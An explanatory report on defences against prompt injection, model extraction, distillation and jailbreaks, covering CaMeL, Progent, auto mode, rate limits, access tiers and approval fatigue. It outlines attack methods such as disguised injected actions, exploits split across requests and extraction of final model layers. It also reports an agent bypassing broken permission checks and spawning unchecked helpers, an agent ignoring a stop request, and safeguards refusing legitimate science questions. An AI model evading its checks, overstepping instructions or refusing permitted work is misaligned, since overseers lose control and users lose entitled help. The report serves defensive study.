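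Several of the study's more striking claims come from simulation. One is that a persistent attacker eventually beats every defence based on prompts or detectors, while the task-based rules never permit a severe action. Aljumaily and colleagues assumed that prompt and detector defences weaken with repeated attempts. Their own runs don't support this assumption for every defence, since a detector combined with special marking of untrusted text stopped all 156 attacks on the larger model. Those attacks were fixed, so an attacker who adapted to the detector might still beat it, but the study doesn't measure how often this would happen. The results on human approval and on tracking which data came from an untrusted source are also simulated.

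Progent is a system that checks rules of this kind, which a language model writes from the user's request. Its developers reported that it cut attack success on the AgentDojo benchmark from 39.9% to 1.0%. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) tested it independently in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, using the small model Qwen2.5-7B both as the agent and to write the rules. Over three runs, attack success fell from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the share of legitimate tasks completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%.

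The average includes a group of office tasks on which no attack succeeded even without Progent. On the other two groups, banking and workplace chat, the attack success rate fell from about 39% to 6%.

Narisetty and colleagues also tried an attack adapted to Progent. Progent's default setting lets the rule-writing model loosen the rules after it sees a tool's results, so they disguised the harmful action as a routine, already-approved step. These attacks succeeded 2.6% of the time, less often than the ordinary attack. The researchers suspect that the milder wording made the agent less likely to obey, which would make this a weak test of Progent. They also tried only one template. They work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds security tools of the same type.

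Agents completed fewer tasks under Progent, whereas the larger model in Aljumaily and colleagues' study completed 99% of legitimate tasks with or without the task-based rules. The smaller model in that study completed more tasks with the rules, 71% compared with 50%, because they blocked its own mistakes. The two studies used different tasks, and people wrote the rules in one while a small language model wrote them in the other.

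Rules are also easier to write for agents that call named tools with specific fields, such as a recipient and a subject line, because code can check those fields. Many coding agents instead write free-form commands, and one command can do several things. To apply Progent's approach to such an agent, *INFUSE* (2026) had to split each command into parts and compare them with a list drawn from the user's task.

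### Separating the plan from the data

With allow-lists and rules, the model that reads the untrusted text still chooses the actions. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, splits these jobs between two models. A privileged model plans the actions without ever seeing untrusted content, and a quarantined model reads that content but has no tools. Willison had proposed this split in 2023. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, explains that the split alone protects the sequence of actions but not the information passed from one action to the next. CaMeL therefore also tracks where each piece of information came from.

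Suppose a user asks, "Send the quarterly report to the person who emailed me last."

1. The privileged model sees only this request. It writes a short program that fetches the latest email, extracts the sender's address, fetches the report and sends it to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs the program line by line, fetches the email and tags it as untrusted.
3. The interpreter gives the email to the quarantined model and asks only for the sender's address.
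4. The interpreter stores the answer. The address keeps the untrusted tag because it came from the email, and the privileged model doesn't see it.
5. The interpreter fetches the report, which has a tag listing the people who may read it.
6. Before sending anything, the interpreter runs a security policy, a short piece of code that checks whether the recipient is on that list. If not, it blocks the email or asks the user.

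An instruction planted in the email to delete the user's files has no effect, because the quarantined model can't delete anything and no step in the program does. The attacker can at most make the quarantined model return a different address. The report then goes out only if the check in the last step allows it.

CaMeL's main guarantee is that only actions planned without knowledge of the untrusted content can run (*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, 2026). The guarantee doesn't cover the recipient's address. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical treatment of such systems, uses a similar email task and states that the tags ensure that changing the untrusted data cannot change any value that tests as trusted. The address tests as untrusted, so an attacker may have chosen it. Without the policy in the last step, CaMeL would carry out the plan and send the report to the attacker.

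The guarantee about actions also requires that the email's contents don't determine which steps run. If a user says, "If the last email is a meeting request, add it to my calendar," the email determines whether the calendar changes, although it still can't add a step that isn't in the program. CaMeL is less suited to tasks that can't be planned in advance. For example, when an agent operates a screen, its next click often depends on what appeared after the last one.

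CaMeL also trusts the user's request, which *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists as a gap in the design. If a user pastes an attacker's text into the request, CaMeL would plan from that text as if the user had written it. The tags and policies must also be correct. If a system fails to mark a document as untrusted, or an insider writes the document, a check based on its source won't stop the attack.

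Tags can miss indirect leaks even when they are correct. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL's creators found two such leaks, one of which reveals information through whether the program stops with an error. CaMeL is also not meant to prevent false text, so an attacker can still distort a summary.

### How well CaMeL works in tests

CaMeL's creators tested it on AgentDojo and reported no successful injections of the kinds it is designed to stop. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

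Chang and colleagues tested CaMeL on harder cases. They classified injections along nine dimensions, such as whether the instruction is visible to the user and whether it aims to change the agent's memory. They checked nine benchmarks and found that 19 of the 144 possible pairings of these properties appeared in none of them. To see whether these gaps matter, they took 40 office tasks from AgentDojo and had a language model rewrite the attacks. The new versions took effect only under a stated condition, stayed on the user's topic, and changed the content of an action or answer without adding an action.

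The table shows the results on the rewritten cases for two older models. PromptArmor is a defence that uses a language model to remove suspected injections before the agent reads the text.

| Model | Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 25% | 35% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | CaMeL | 2.5% | 25% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | PromptArmor | 5% | 35% |
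| GPT-4o mini | None | 45% | 70% |
| GPT-4o mini | CaMeL | 5% | 32.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | PromptArmor | 12.5% | 75% |

With CaMeL, attack success on the newer GPT-5.6-Luna fell from 17.5% to 2.5%, and the model completed 27.5% of the tasks. With PromptArmor, 7.5% of the attacks succeeded and the model completed 90% of the tasks. None of the original 40 attacks worked on Luna even without a defence, so the original benchmark would have shown no difference between the defences.

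Each figure comes from one run of 40 cases, so 2.5% is a single success. The falls from ten successes to one and from 18 to two are unlikely to be due to chance, but the fall from seven to one on Luna could more easily be.

CaMeL's low attack success rates are somewhat surprising, because its guarantee about actions doesn't cover attacks that only change content. Its policies may have blocked some of these attacks, and others may have failed only because CaMeL failed at the task. For example, an attacker can't change the time of a meeting unless the agent creates the meeting, and an agent that completes a quarter of its tasks gives the attacker few chances. The published rates don't separate these explanations.

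The attackers in these tests didn't adapt to either defence. Many operators would choose PromptArmor on the figures alone, but the adaptive attacks described earlier beat most of the filters they targeted. CaMeL's guarantee doesn't depend on recognising an attack, so an attacker gains nothing from better wording as long as CaMeL's assumptions hold.

### Auto mode in Anthropic's browser tests

Auto mode, a setting in Anthropic's agent products, combines an input defence with a permission control. The injection detectors described earlier, which Anthropic calls probes, check what the tools return. A separate classifier then examines each action the model proposes and blocks those that look dangerous. Unlike the rules above, this permission control depends on a trained model's judgement.

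In September 2026, Anthropic tested auto mode in 110 browser scenarios, with ten attempts at each.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded without safeguards | With auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.09% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.04% | 0.09% |

For Fable 5.1, successful attacks fell from 29 in 1,100 attempts to none. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% if the attempts are independent, or 2.7% if each scenario counts only once.

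The test can't show how much of the gain came from blocking actions, because Anthropic compared using neither layer with using both and published no browser results for either layer alone. In the coding tests described earlier, the probes alone cut successful attacks against Fable 5.1 by more than three quarters, so they may explain much of the improvement here. The comparison also overstates what a user of Claude Cowork, the product tested, would gain by switching on auto mode, because Cowork always runs the probes.

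Testers had also developed the attacks against the older Claude Opus 4.7, without adapting them to auto mode. The zero result is good evidence that auto mode stops attacks written without it in mind, but weak evidence that it would stop an attacker who can practise against it.

Most of the 29 successes without safeguards came through fallback models. Claude Opus 4.8 took over in about 11% of the attempts and accounted for 20 of the successes:

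20 ÷ (0.11 × 1,100) ≈ 0.17, or 17%

Where no fallback occurred, in about 84% of attempts, there were only eight successes:

8 ÷ (0.84 × 1,100) ≈ 0.009, or 0.9%

The attempts that triggered a fallback may have differed in other ways, but the gap is large. If an operator relies on a model's resistance to injection, the protection depends on which model answers. A read-only login gives the same protection with either model.

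That protection disappears if the agent can turn it off. In its internal use of the same model, Anthropic found rare cases in which the agent worked around broken permission checks, and very rare ones in which it started helper agents with the checks disabled. These cases made up less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, and the agent was trying to finish the user's task. Still, operators should keep permission settings where the agent isn't authorized to change them.

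### Should developers harden the model or constrain the system first?

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) sorts defences by where they act. Some change the model through training, some filter or rearrange what it reads, and some enforce limits outside it. Few people argue for using only one kind, but there is disagreement about which to rely on most.

Anthropic has published much of the evidence for hardening the model. It reported significant progress in making its browser agent resist an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts at each environment. Fable 5.1's 1.0% rate on the Gray Swan benchmark is further evidence. A hardened model protects every customer, including those who never write a rule. It can also decline some harmful requests that a permission control would let through, such as an instruction to put a false figure in a report. Hardening also keeps the agent flexible, whereas CaMeL has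 trouble with tasks whose steps depend on what the agent finds.

Willison, CaMeL's creators, Narisetty and colleagues, and Aljumaily and colleagues are among those who would constrain the system first. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and OpenAI's guidance to agent designers similarly recommend planning for injections that succeed. Willison's *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) discusses a paper by 11 researchers from organisations including IBM, ETH Zurich, Google and Microsoft, who propose giving up some of an agent's generality so that untrusted text can't trigger consequential actions. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), Willison wrote that CaMeL was the first proposal in two and a half years that he considered real progress towards a robust solution. *Applying Security Engineering to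 Prompt Injection Security* (2025), a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, also said it seemed an important advance.

Critics of relying on detection argue mainly that an attacker can keep trying. Willison distrusts products that promise to catch 95% of attacks, because in web security that is a failing grade. Narisetty and colleagues add that programmers defeated SQL injection by changing how databases receive commands, not by getting better at spotting malicious text. The comparison supports enforcing limits outside the model, but such limits may not solve the problem as completely, because ordinary language has no fixed grammar that separates commands from data.

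Constraints still leave some attacks for the model to detect, which limits this argument. Chang and colleagues note that attacks by insiders, or through wrongly labelled sources, still require a judgement about the text itself. So do the fake shops described earlier, because the user has authorised the payment and only the shop is false. But the case for constraining the system first is stronger for theft, deletion and unwanted messages, because an operator can often list the permitted actions in advance, and the limit holds even when the model makes a mistake.

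The two approaches also work together. When Aljumaily and colleagues added text marking and a detector to their task-based rules, none of the 156 attacks succeeded on either model. The larger model still completed every legitimate task, but the smaller one completed only 44%, down from 71% with the rules alone.

The biggest gap in the case for constraints is the lack of strong adaptive tests. Narisetty and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that no one had yet subjected systems such as CaMeL and Progent to the kind of independent, systematic attack that broke most of the model-based defences. An attacker can't use a prompt to override a rule enforced by ordinary code, but might reach the same goal using only actions the rules permit. Narisetty and colleagues plan to test that attack next.

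## Does limiting who may query a model, how often and what it returns reduce attacks?

Query controls matter most when the attacker is a customer who wants only the model's answers. Model extraction is the clearest case, because the attacker can build a copy of the model entirely from queries and responses.

### What confidence scores give away

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed how few queries a copy can take. Their simplest target was logistic regression, a model that multiplies each feature of an input by a weight, adds a constant, and converts the total into a confidence score between 0 and 1:

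confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β))

Here x is the list of features, w the weights and β the constant. Anyone who sees the score can undo the conversion:

ln(confidence / (1 − confidence)) = w·x + β

The attacker chose x, so each answer gives one linear equation in the unknown weights and constant. A model with d features has d + 1 unknowns, and d + 1 random queries are almost always enough to solve for them. An attacker would recover the exact parameters of a loan model with 20 features after 21 queries.

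On Amazon's service, the researchers copied one such model with 650 queries in 70 seconds and another with 1,485 queries in 149 seconds. On another service, BigML, they copied two decision trees, which classify an input by applying a series of tests to it. The equation method doesn't work on trees, but the confidence scores helped the researchers identify which path an input had taken through the tree. The larger BigML attack took 4,013 queries, which would cost about $20 at the service's highest rate of $5 per thousand. All four copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. The researchers had trained the target models in their own accounts, so no company lost anything.

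The obvious countermeasure is to return only the predicted label. Tramèr and colleagues tested this on several kinds of model and still produced copies that matched on more than 99% of possible inputs, but some attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries. If that largest increase applied to the second Amazon model, at Amazon's speed of a tenth of a second per query, the attack would take

1,485 × 100 × 0.1 ≈ 14,900 seconds, or about 4 hours

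Withholding scores on its own therefore costs the attacker an afternoon. It would matter more alongside a tight cap on queries.

### Commercial services and language models

The models attacked in 2016 were small, and the researchers usually knew what type they were. In *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited* (2023), Liang, Li and colleagues tried to copy commercial services from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and the face recognition company Face++ without knowing how the companies' models were built. They sent each service real photographs or reviews and trained their own model to give the same answers. They judged the copies mainly by fidelity, the share of test inputs on which the copy and the original give the same label.

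On one set of faces, fidelity ranged from 64% for Amazon's emotion recognition to 84% for Microsoft's. Amazon's service was not necessarily better protected, because it sorted faces into eight emotions and the others into seven, and the companies' training data probably differed too. Making the confidence scores coarser weakened the attacks, but Liang and colleagues judged the effect too small to rely on.

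Real services were harder to copy than laboratory models in some ways. Several methods for getting more out of each query had worked well in earlier experiments but helped little or made results worse on real services. The services also rejected images of random noise, which blocks attackers who have no real photographs and rely on synthetic images.

The study also used 1.7 million queries made to the same kinds of service between 2020 and 2022. Updates to a provider's model changed how well attacks worked, but Liang and colleagues saw signs that providers were investing little in protection. A service could become harder to copy because its provider had retrained it for reasons unrelated to protection.

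The best-known result for language models is in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024). The last layer of a language model turns an internal list of d numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary, which usually has tens of thousands of entries. Every list of scores is therefore a mixture of the same d underlying lists. An attacker who collects enough score lists can find d by counting the independent ones, and can use the full collection to recover the last layer, apart from an unknown change of coordinates.

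"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" describes an attack that recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20, and estimates that doing the same to GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost under $2,000. The attack relied on log probabilities and on a setting that lets customers make chosen tokens more likely. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. Few customers need both features together, so restricting the combination affected few of them. The attack recovered only one layer, which is much less than a working copy of the model.

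### Copying a model by training on its answers

A competitor can get much of a language model's value without any of its parameters, by collecting its answers and training another model on them. This is called distillation. Withholding log probabilities doesn't prevent it, because the competitor can train on the text alone, which the service has to return to its customers.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The same month, Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning. A model's reasoning is especially useful for training because it shows how the model reached an answer, so providers that show only a summary limit what a copier can learn.

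Anthropic said it was building detectors for such traffic and tightening its checks on accounts. A provider could also answer suspected copiers with a weaker model, so that they would train on that model's output instead. Neither Anthropic nor Google appears to have published figures on how much copying its measures prevented.

Price alone is unlikely to stop a rival AI company. Anthropic charges $40 per million output tokens for its newest model, Fable 5.2. If each of 16 million answers were 1,000 tokens long, the output would cost

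16,000,000 × 1,000 × $40 ÷ 1,000,000 = $640,000

Input tokens would add to this, but the total would still be small for a company that trains large models.

### Rate limits and multiple accounts

A rate limit works by making an attack take longer. If an attack needs Q queries, each account may send b queries a day, and the attacker has n accounts, then

days needed = Q / (n × b)

The table shows the attacks described so far under a strict limit of 100 queries a day. The evasion figure is the average from Eykholt and colleagues' image classifier, and the third row assumes the hundredfold increase from withholding scores.

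| Attack | Queries | One account | 100 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evading an image classifier | 63 | Under a day | Under a day |
| Copying the second Amazon model, with scores | 1,485 | 15 days | Under a day |
| The same, with labels only | 148,500 | 4 years | 15 days |
| Distillation on the scale Anthropic reported | 16 million | 438 years | 4.4 years |

A limit of 100 queries a day makes the last two attacks impractical from one account. But the distillers had about 24,000 accounts and could have sent 16 million queries in a week without exceeding it. They averaged roughly 670 exchanges per account over the whole campaign. A busy programmer might exceed that in a few days, so a limit low enough to stop the distillers would also have stopped ordinary customers.

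The provider therefore has to make accounts expensive or detect that many of them belong to the same attacker. If a fake account costs $1 to set up, 24,000 accounts cost $24,000. An identity check that raised the cost to $50 per account would bring the total to $1.2 million, more than the answers themselves cost in the example above. An identity check can thus make a rate limit more effective even if it never detects a false identity, as long as false identities are expensive.

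Unusual patterns of use can also reveal that someone is trying to copy a model. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) gives the example of a translation customer who appears to live in France but queries many language pairs, none of which includes French. The customer may have a good reason, so the provider might check before blocking the account.

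Rate limits do much less against attacks that need few queries. In Nasr and colleagues' tests of prompt injection defences, the median successful search needed between 13 and 110 queries, depending on the defence and the model. A limit of 100 queries a day would have delayed most of those attackers by no more than a day. Jailbreaking can be similarly quick once someone has found a technique that works.

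These are calculations from measured query counts, and they assume the attacker doesn't give up. To measure the effect of a real limit, a provider would have to change it and report how much copying fell. No provider seems to have published such a test.

### Why providers check identities

Whether a request is dangerous can depend on who makes it. Breaking into a company's network is a crime unless the company has authorized it, as when it hires someone to test its security. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. It classes break-ins as high-risk dual use, where the danger depends on who is asking and under what authority. In July 2026 it planned to block high-risk dual-use requests for all users of Fable 5 until it had better ways to restrict access to people it trusted.

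Capability tiers, such as Fable 5.2 for the public and Mythos 5.2 for verified organisations, are one way to limit who can query a model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos customers must by default let the company keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring, which could help it catch a malicious customer who passed vetting.

An access tier can also remove only some safeguards. When Anthropic launched the first Fable and Mythos pair in June, VKTR reported that the company planned to give some biomedical researchers a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber protections still in place. This applies least privilege to customers, since biologists rarely need help with hacking.

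OpenAI's equivalent is the Daybreak programme, with the Blue and Red tiers and identity checks described earlier. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), in June OpenAI gave unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted security researchers and to government and corporate partners.

How much an access tier protects depends on what the public version can still do. In Fable 5.1, released in September, a small detector screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activity. It passes anything related to cybersecurity to a second model, which helps decide whether to block it. On most interfaces, Claude Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests instead, so Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 gives an attacker no more help with hacking than Opus 4.8 does. Mythos 5.1, tested with the safeguards off, wrote working exploits for known flaws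 in Firefox's JavaScript engine in 245 of 250 trials, although the test left out some of the browser's protections. Keeping that ability from the public depends on the blocking, which customers can try to bypass by jailbreaking.

### Jailbreaking the public version

Fable 5's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). That figure includes harmless requests, so it is weak evidence of how many attackers the safeguards stopped.

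Soon after the launch, Amazon researchers found a jailbreak that made Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write an exploit. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the US government then put export controls on both models, and Anthropic suspended them worldwide. The government lifted the controls 19 days later, and Fable 5 returned with a new classifier. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, a figure that comes from a fixed test of that technique alone.

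The UK AI Security Institute had also tested the launch version. SC Media reports that within a few hours the institute's testers found a jailbreak that worked for single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two days they could also make the model take several harmful steps in a row with tools, but they couldn't complete a long attack. The institute warned that these times didn't measure how robust the safeguards were, because it had little time to test and had to adapt its methods.

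Outside testers did worse against Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic, which hired the first two in the table.

| Tester | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours, over 6,500 requests | No working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone; four with a weaker model's help |
| 10a Labs | Over 6,700 prompts | No output that could be weaponised |
| Gray Swan, code | 24 files with known flaws | Flaws found, which the policy allows, but no working exploits |
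| Gray Swan, questions | 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions | Useful answers to two dual-use questions |

By the rule of three, Gray Swan's zero successes on 100 harmful questions are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

The four exploits built with a weaker model suggest that checking requests one at a time can miss an attack split across several requests. The testers divided the work into pieces that each looked defensive or educational, and no request to Fable 5.1 revealed the overall goal. The weaker model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models would do about as well on their own, which would mean Fable 5.1 added little, but it doesn't report testing this. An identity check wouldn't have helped either, because the policy allows any customer to make these requests.

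Anthropic also ran an automated attacker that could call the model 400 times per task, learn when the classifier had blocked it, and go back to try a different approach. Fable 5.1 resisted these attacks about as well as Fable 5. The attacker could continue however often it was blocked, whereas a customer might lose the account, so the test does not measure any protection that bans would add.

Counting jailbreaks can mislead because some are much more serious than others. Anthropic has proposed a severity scale from 0 to 4, based on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. For example, a jailbreak that leads a model to discover Log4Shell, a severe flaw made public in December 2021, would have scored highly just before then. It scores zero today because any scanner can find the flaw.

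How a customer reaches the model can also matter. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on plainly harmful requests without its production classifiers. The model gave a harmful response 5.3% of the time through the API with no system prompt, and 0.5% of the time with the instructions used in Anthropic's chat product. Anthropic grades strictly, and many of the API failures were answers that discouraged drug use but included too much detail. Still, only API customers can leave out those instructions.

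These tests measure how well the public version resists people who haven't been vetted, not whether vetting customers reduces misuse. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published how often vetted customers misuse a model, or how many attackers it has turned away through vetting.

### Stolen credentials

An attacker who buys a stolen key avoids the identity check because the key's owner has already passed it. The underground trade in these keys therefore weakens the argument that identity checks make extra accounts expensive.

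A rate limit still helps here, because the thief has only until someone notices:

requests stolen ≤ requests allowed per minute × minutes until the key is cancelled

A cap of 1,000 requests a minute would have held the thief in CrowdStrike's case to 2,000 requests in two minutes, instead of nearly 200,000. But if nobody had noticed for a day, the cap would have allowed 1.44 million. Alerts and quickly cancelling stolen access therefore matter at least as much as the cap.

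Stolen keys are a bigger problem for capability tiers, because a vetted customer's key may unlock answers that the public can't get. OpenAI's list of approved internet addresses makes a copied key less useful, but it doesn't stop an attacker who is already inside the customer's network. VKTR carried a report that an unauthorised group had gained access to one of Anthropic's restricted models within days of its launch. However the group got in, the incident suggests that people who aren't approved customers can still gain access to a restricted model.

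### Can design choices replace a robust model?

Raff and colleagues argue that most companies should restrict access and redesign the surrounding system before training a robust model, one that attackers can't reliably fool. Robust training can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing as standard training, and the resulting model is usually less accurate on ordinary inputs.

Their argument rests on a simple cost model. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. Assume that attacks always fool the ordinary model, while the robust model makes mistakes on them only as often as on other inputs. If every mistake costs the same, the two models do equally well when

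(1 − p)(1 − A) + p = 1 − A + z

which simplifies to z = pA. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, robustness is worth having only if it costs less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. In Eykholt and colleagues' experiment, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 93% to 83%. By this formula, about 11% of inputs would have to be attacks to justify that loss, even before counting the cost of training.

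It may be cheaper to lower p, the share of inputs that are attacks. Raff and colleagues suggest requiring a credit card or security key to use the model, adding hand-written rules that are hard to get around, and retraining regularly so that attacks go out of date. A company can estimate how many inputs are attacks by auditing a random sample of predictions. In eight documented cases, Raff and colleagues found robust training most useful when a break-in had already exposed data, or when the model runs on customers' own machines, as antivirus software does, and attackers can take it apart. Attackers can't take apart a hosted model in this way as long as its parameters stay private.

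They also call model theft unrealistic, arguing that building a model is usually easier than copying one and that the copy would always lag behind. Copying a translation service with over 100 languages, for example, would mean repeating the attack more than 5,000 times to cover every pair. The distillation campaigns of 2026 are strong evidence against their argument as a general rule. The accused companies could already build their own models and apparently still found 16 million exchanges with Claude worthwhile. A distiller can also choose to copy only the abilities it lacks.

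The strongest objection to the wider argument is that mistakes don't all cost the same. If a successful attack costs k times as much as an ordinary mistake, the acceptable loss of accuracy becomes

z = kpA / (1 − p + kp)

With the same 95% accuracy and 1% of attacks, the acceptable loss of accuracy rises from 0.95 points to 8.7 when k is 10, and to 48 when k is 100. Raff and colleagues accept that a successful attack can cost this much more than an ordinary error, and give the example of a fraudulent loan whose money ends up abroad. A photo-sorting service probably has a low k, so sign-up checks may be enough. For a model that can write exploits, one successful attack could do more harm than thousands of ordinary errors, so a more robust model could be justified even if few attackers get past the checks.

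## What do access controls cost, and when do they make attacks easier?

Access controls cost time, and people who lose time to a control look for ways around it. Approval prompts are the best-measured example.

### Approval prompts and habit

In the simplest arrangement, the agent's software asks the user to allow or refuse each action. This should help because users know what they asked for, and text planted in an email can't give that approval for them. But the software has to block each action until the user answers. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) mentions a safety researcher who merely told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox and didn't stop when she told it to.

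Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked before running commands or changing files unless the user chose another setting. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published by March 2026, reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Some users had switched to other settings in between and no longer saw the prompts, so the rise may not mean that users became more careless.

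A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of prompts if one in 100 were dangerous. An experiment in the August post is better evidence of carelessness. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work, and partway through each session one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, as habit would produce. The testers weren't working on their own code, though, so they had little to lose, and an engineer guarding a company's live database would probably do better. Anthropic also sells the feature that the study favoured.

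People get into the habit of approving permission prompts because most are harmless and approving them lets the work continue. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when short of time. Reading carefully may not help much. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a set-up script, which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. The problem is older than AI agents. Earlier research summarised by Yan found that people overlook or misunderstand permissions, and that repeated privacy notices add up to a substantial burden.

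People did much better in Yan's own experiment, in which 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. They saw only 18 prompts, all in plain language, and more than a third should have been refused. The coding testers reviewed commands, and only one prompt in their session was dangerous.

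### Users who switch the prompts off

Too many permission prompts can leave a user less protected than a milder control would. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can run almost any program. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. If someone plants an instruction in a file the agent reads during one of those sessions, no permission prompt will stop the agent from acting on it.

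*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of problems and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to act without asking. Because the sample leaves out uses where nothing went wrong, it can't show how often that setting causes problems.

Attackers can also exploit an approver's fatigue by flooding them with requests. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) found that in simulations, flooding always succeeded when the system didn't limit requests. With limits, it still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time in most designs. The approvers were simulated, so the percentages may not apply to people.

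### Fewer prompts without wider access

The easiest way to reduce permission prompts is a rule that always allows a type of action, but *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that such rules silently widen what the agent can do. Several alternatives at least partly avoid this.

The software can stop asking about actions that do little harm. In auto mode, Claude Code reads and searches files without a check. It also edits files inside the project folder without one, because the user can review those changes later. It still needs a check before sending data out.

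Running an agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment it can't act outside, removes the need for most permission prompts. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation.

The user can also approve a plan instead of each step. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of individual requests, so they evidently read the plans. Many of those rejections are probably about how to write the program rather than about safety. Approving a plan limits access only if software prevents the agent from deviating from it, and Zhang and colleagues tested planning agents without such software.

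A classifier can instead take over the routine decisions. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the paid testers. The earlier engineering post reported that it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from Anthropic's staff and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. Anthropic concedes that switching to the classifier is arguably a downgrade for someone who carefully reviews every action.

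Yan's experiment compared three of these designs. In the second, a model let routine actions through and passed the rest to the user to decide. In the third, users set their own rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

| Who decides | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user, every time | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
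| A model, which asks about some actions | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| The user's own rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

The model removed almost half the prompts, apparently with little loss of protection, because it still prompted users about all seven unrequested actions. Participants who set their own rules chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. They approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% among participants who reviewed every action by hand, and this difference is harder to explain.

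Selection could explain part of that difference, since people who had chosen "never" for a category weren't asked about it. But even with those automatic blocks counted, more unrequested actions went through in the rules group. Setting rules may have made participants feel safer, though Yan didn't test this. Yan also recruited some of the rules group separately, so the groups may have differed from the start.

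*Approve What, Exactly?* concludes from its simulations that showing fewer approval prompts helps only if the remaining ones concern the actions that matter. Even that wasn't enough in Yan's study, where most of the dangerous actions still produced a prompt and people approved them.

### Legitimate work that safeguards block

False positives, harmless requests that a safeguard blocks, affect some users much more than others, which an average doesn't show. Anthropic's figure for Fable 5, under 5% of sessions, covers all users, most of whom never ask about viruses or exploits. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that when the testing company Artificial Analysis ran its general tasks, about 8% went to the fallback model, and most of those were science questions. Another company, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions.

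Anthropic loosened Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards in August 2026. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the change reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing, mainly by letting through everyday questions such as how to interpret a lab result. If Anthropic was right that these requests were harmless, more than four in five of the earlier biology fallbacks were unnecessary. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the public model still blocks dual-use work such as virology and toxicology, so scientists in those fields gained least.

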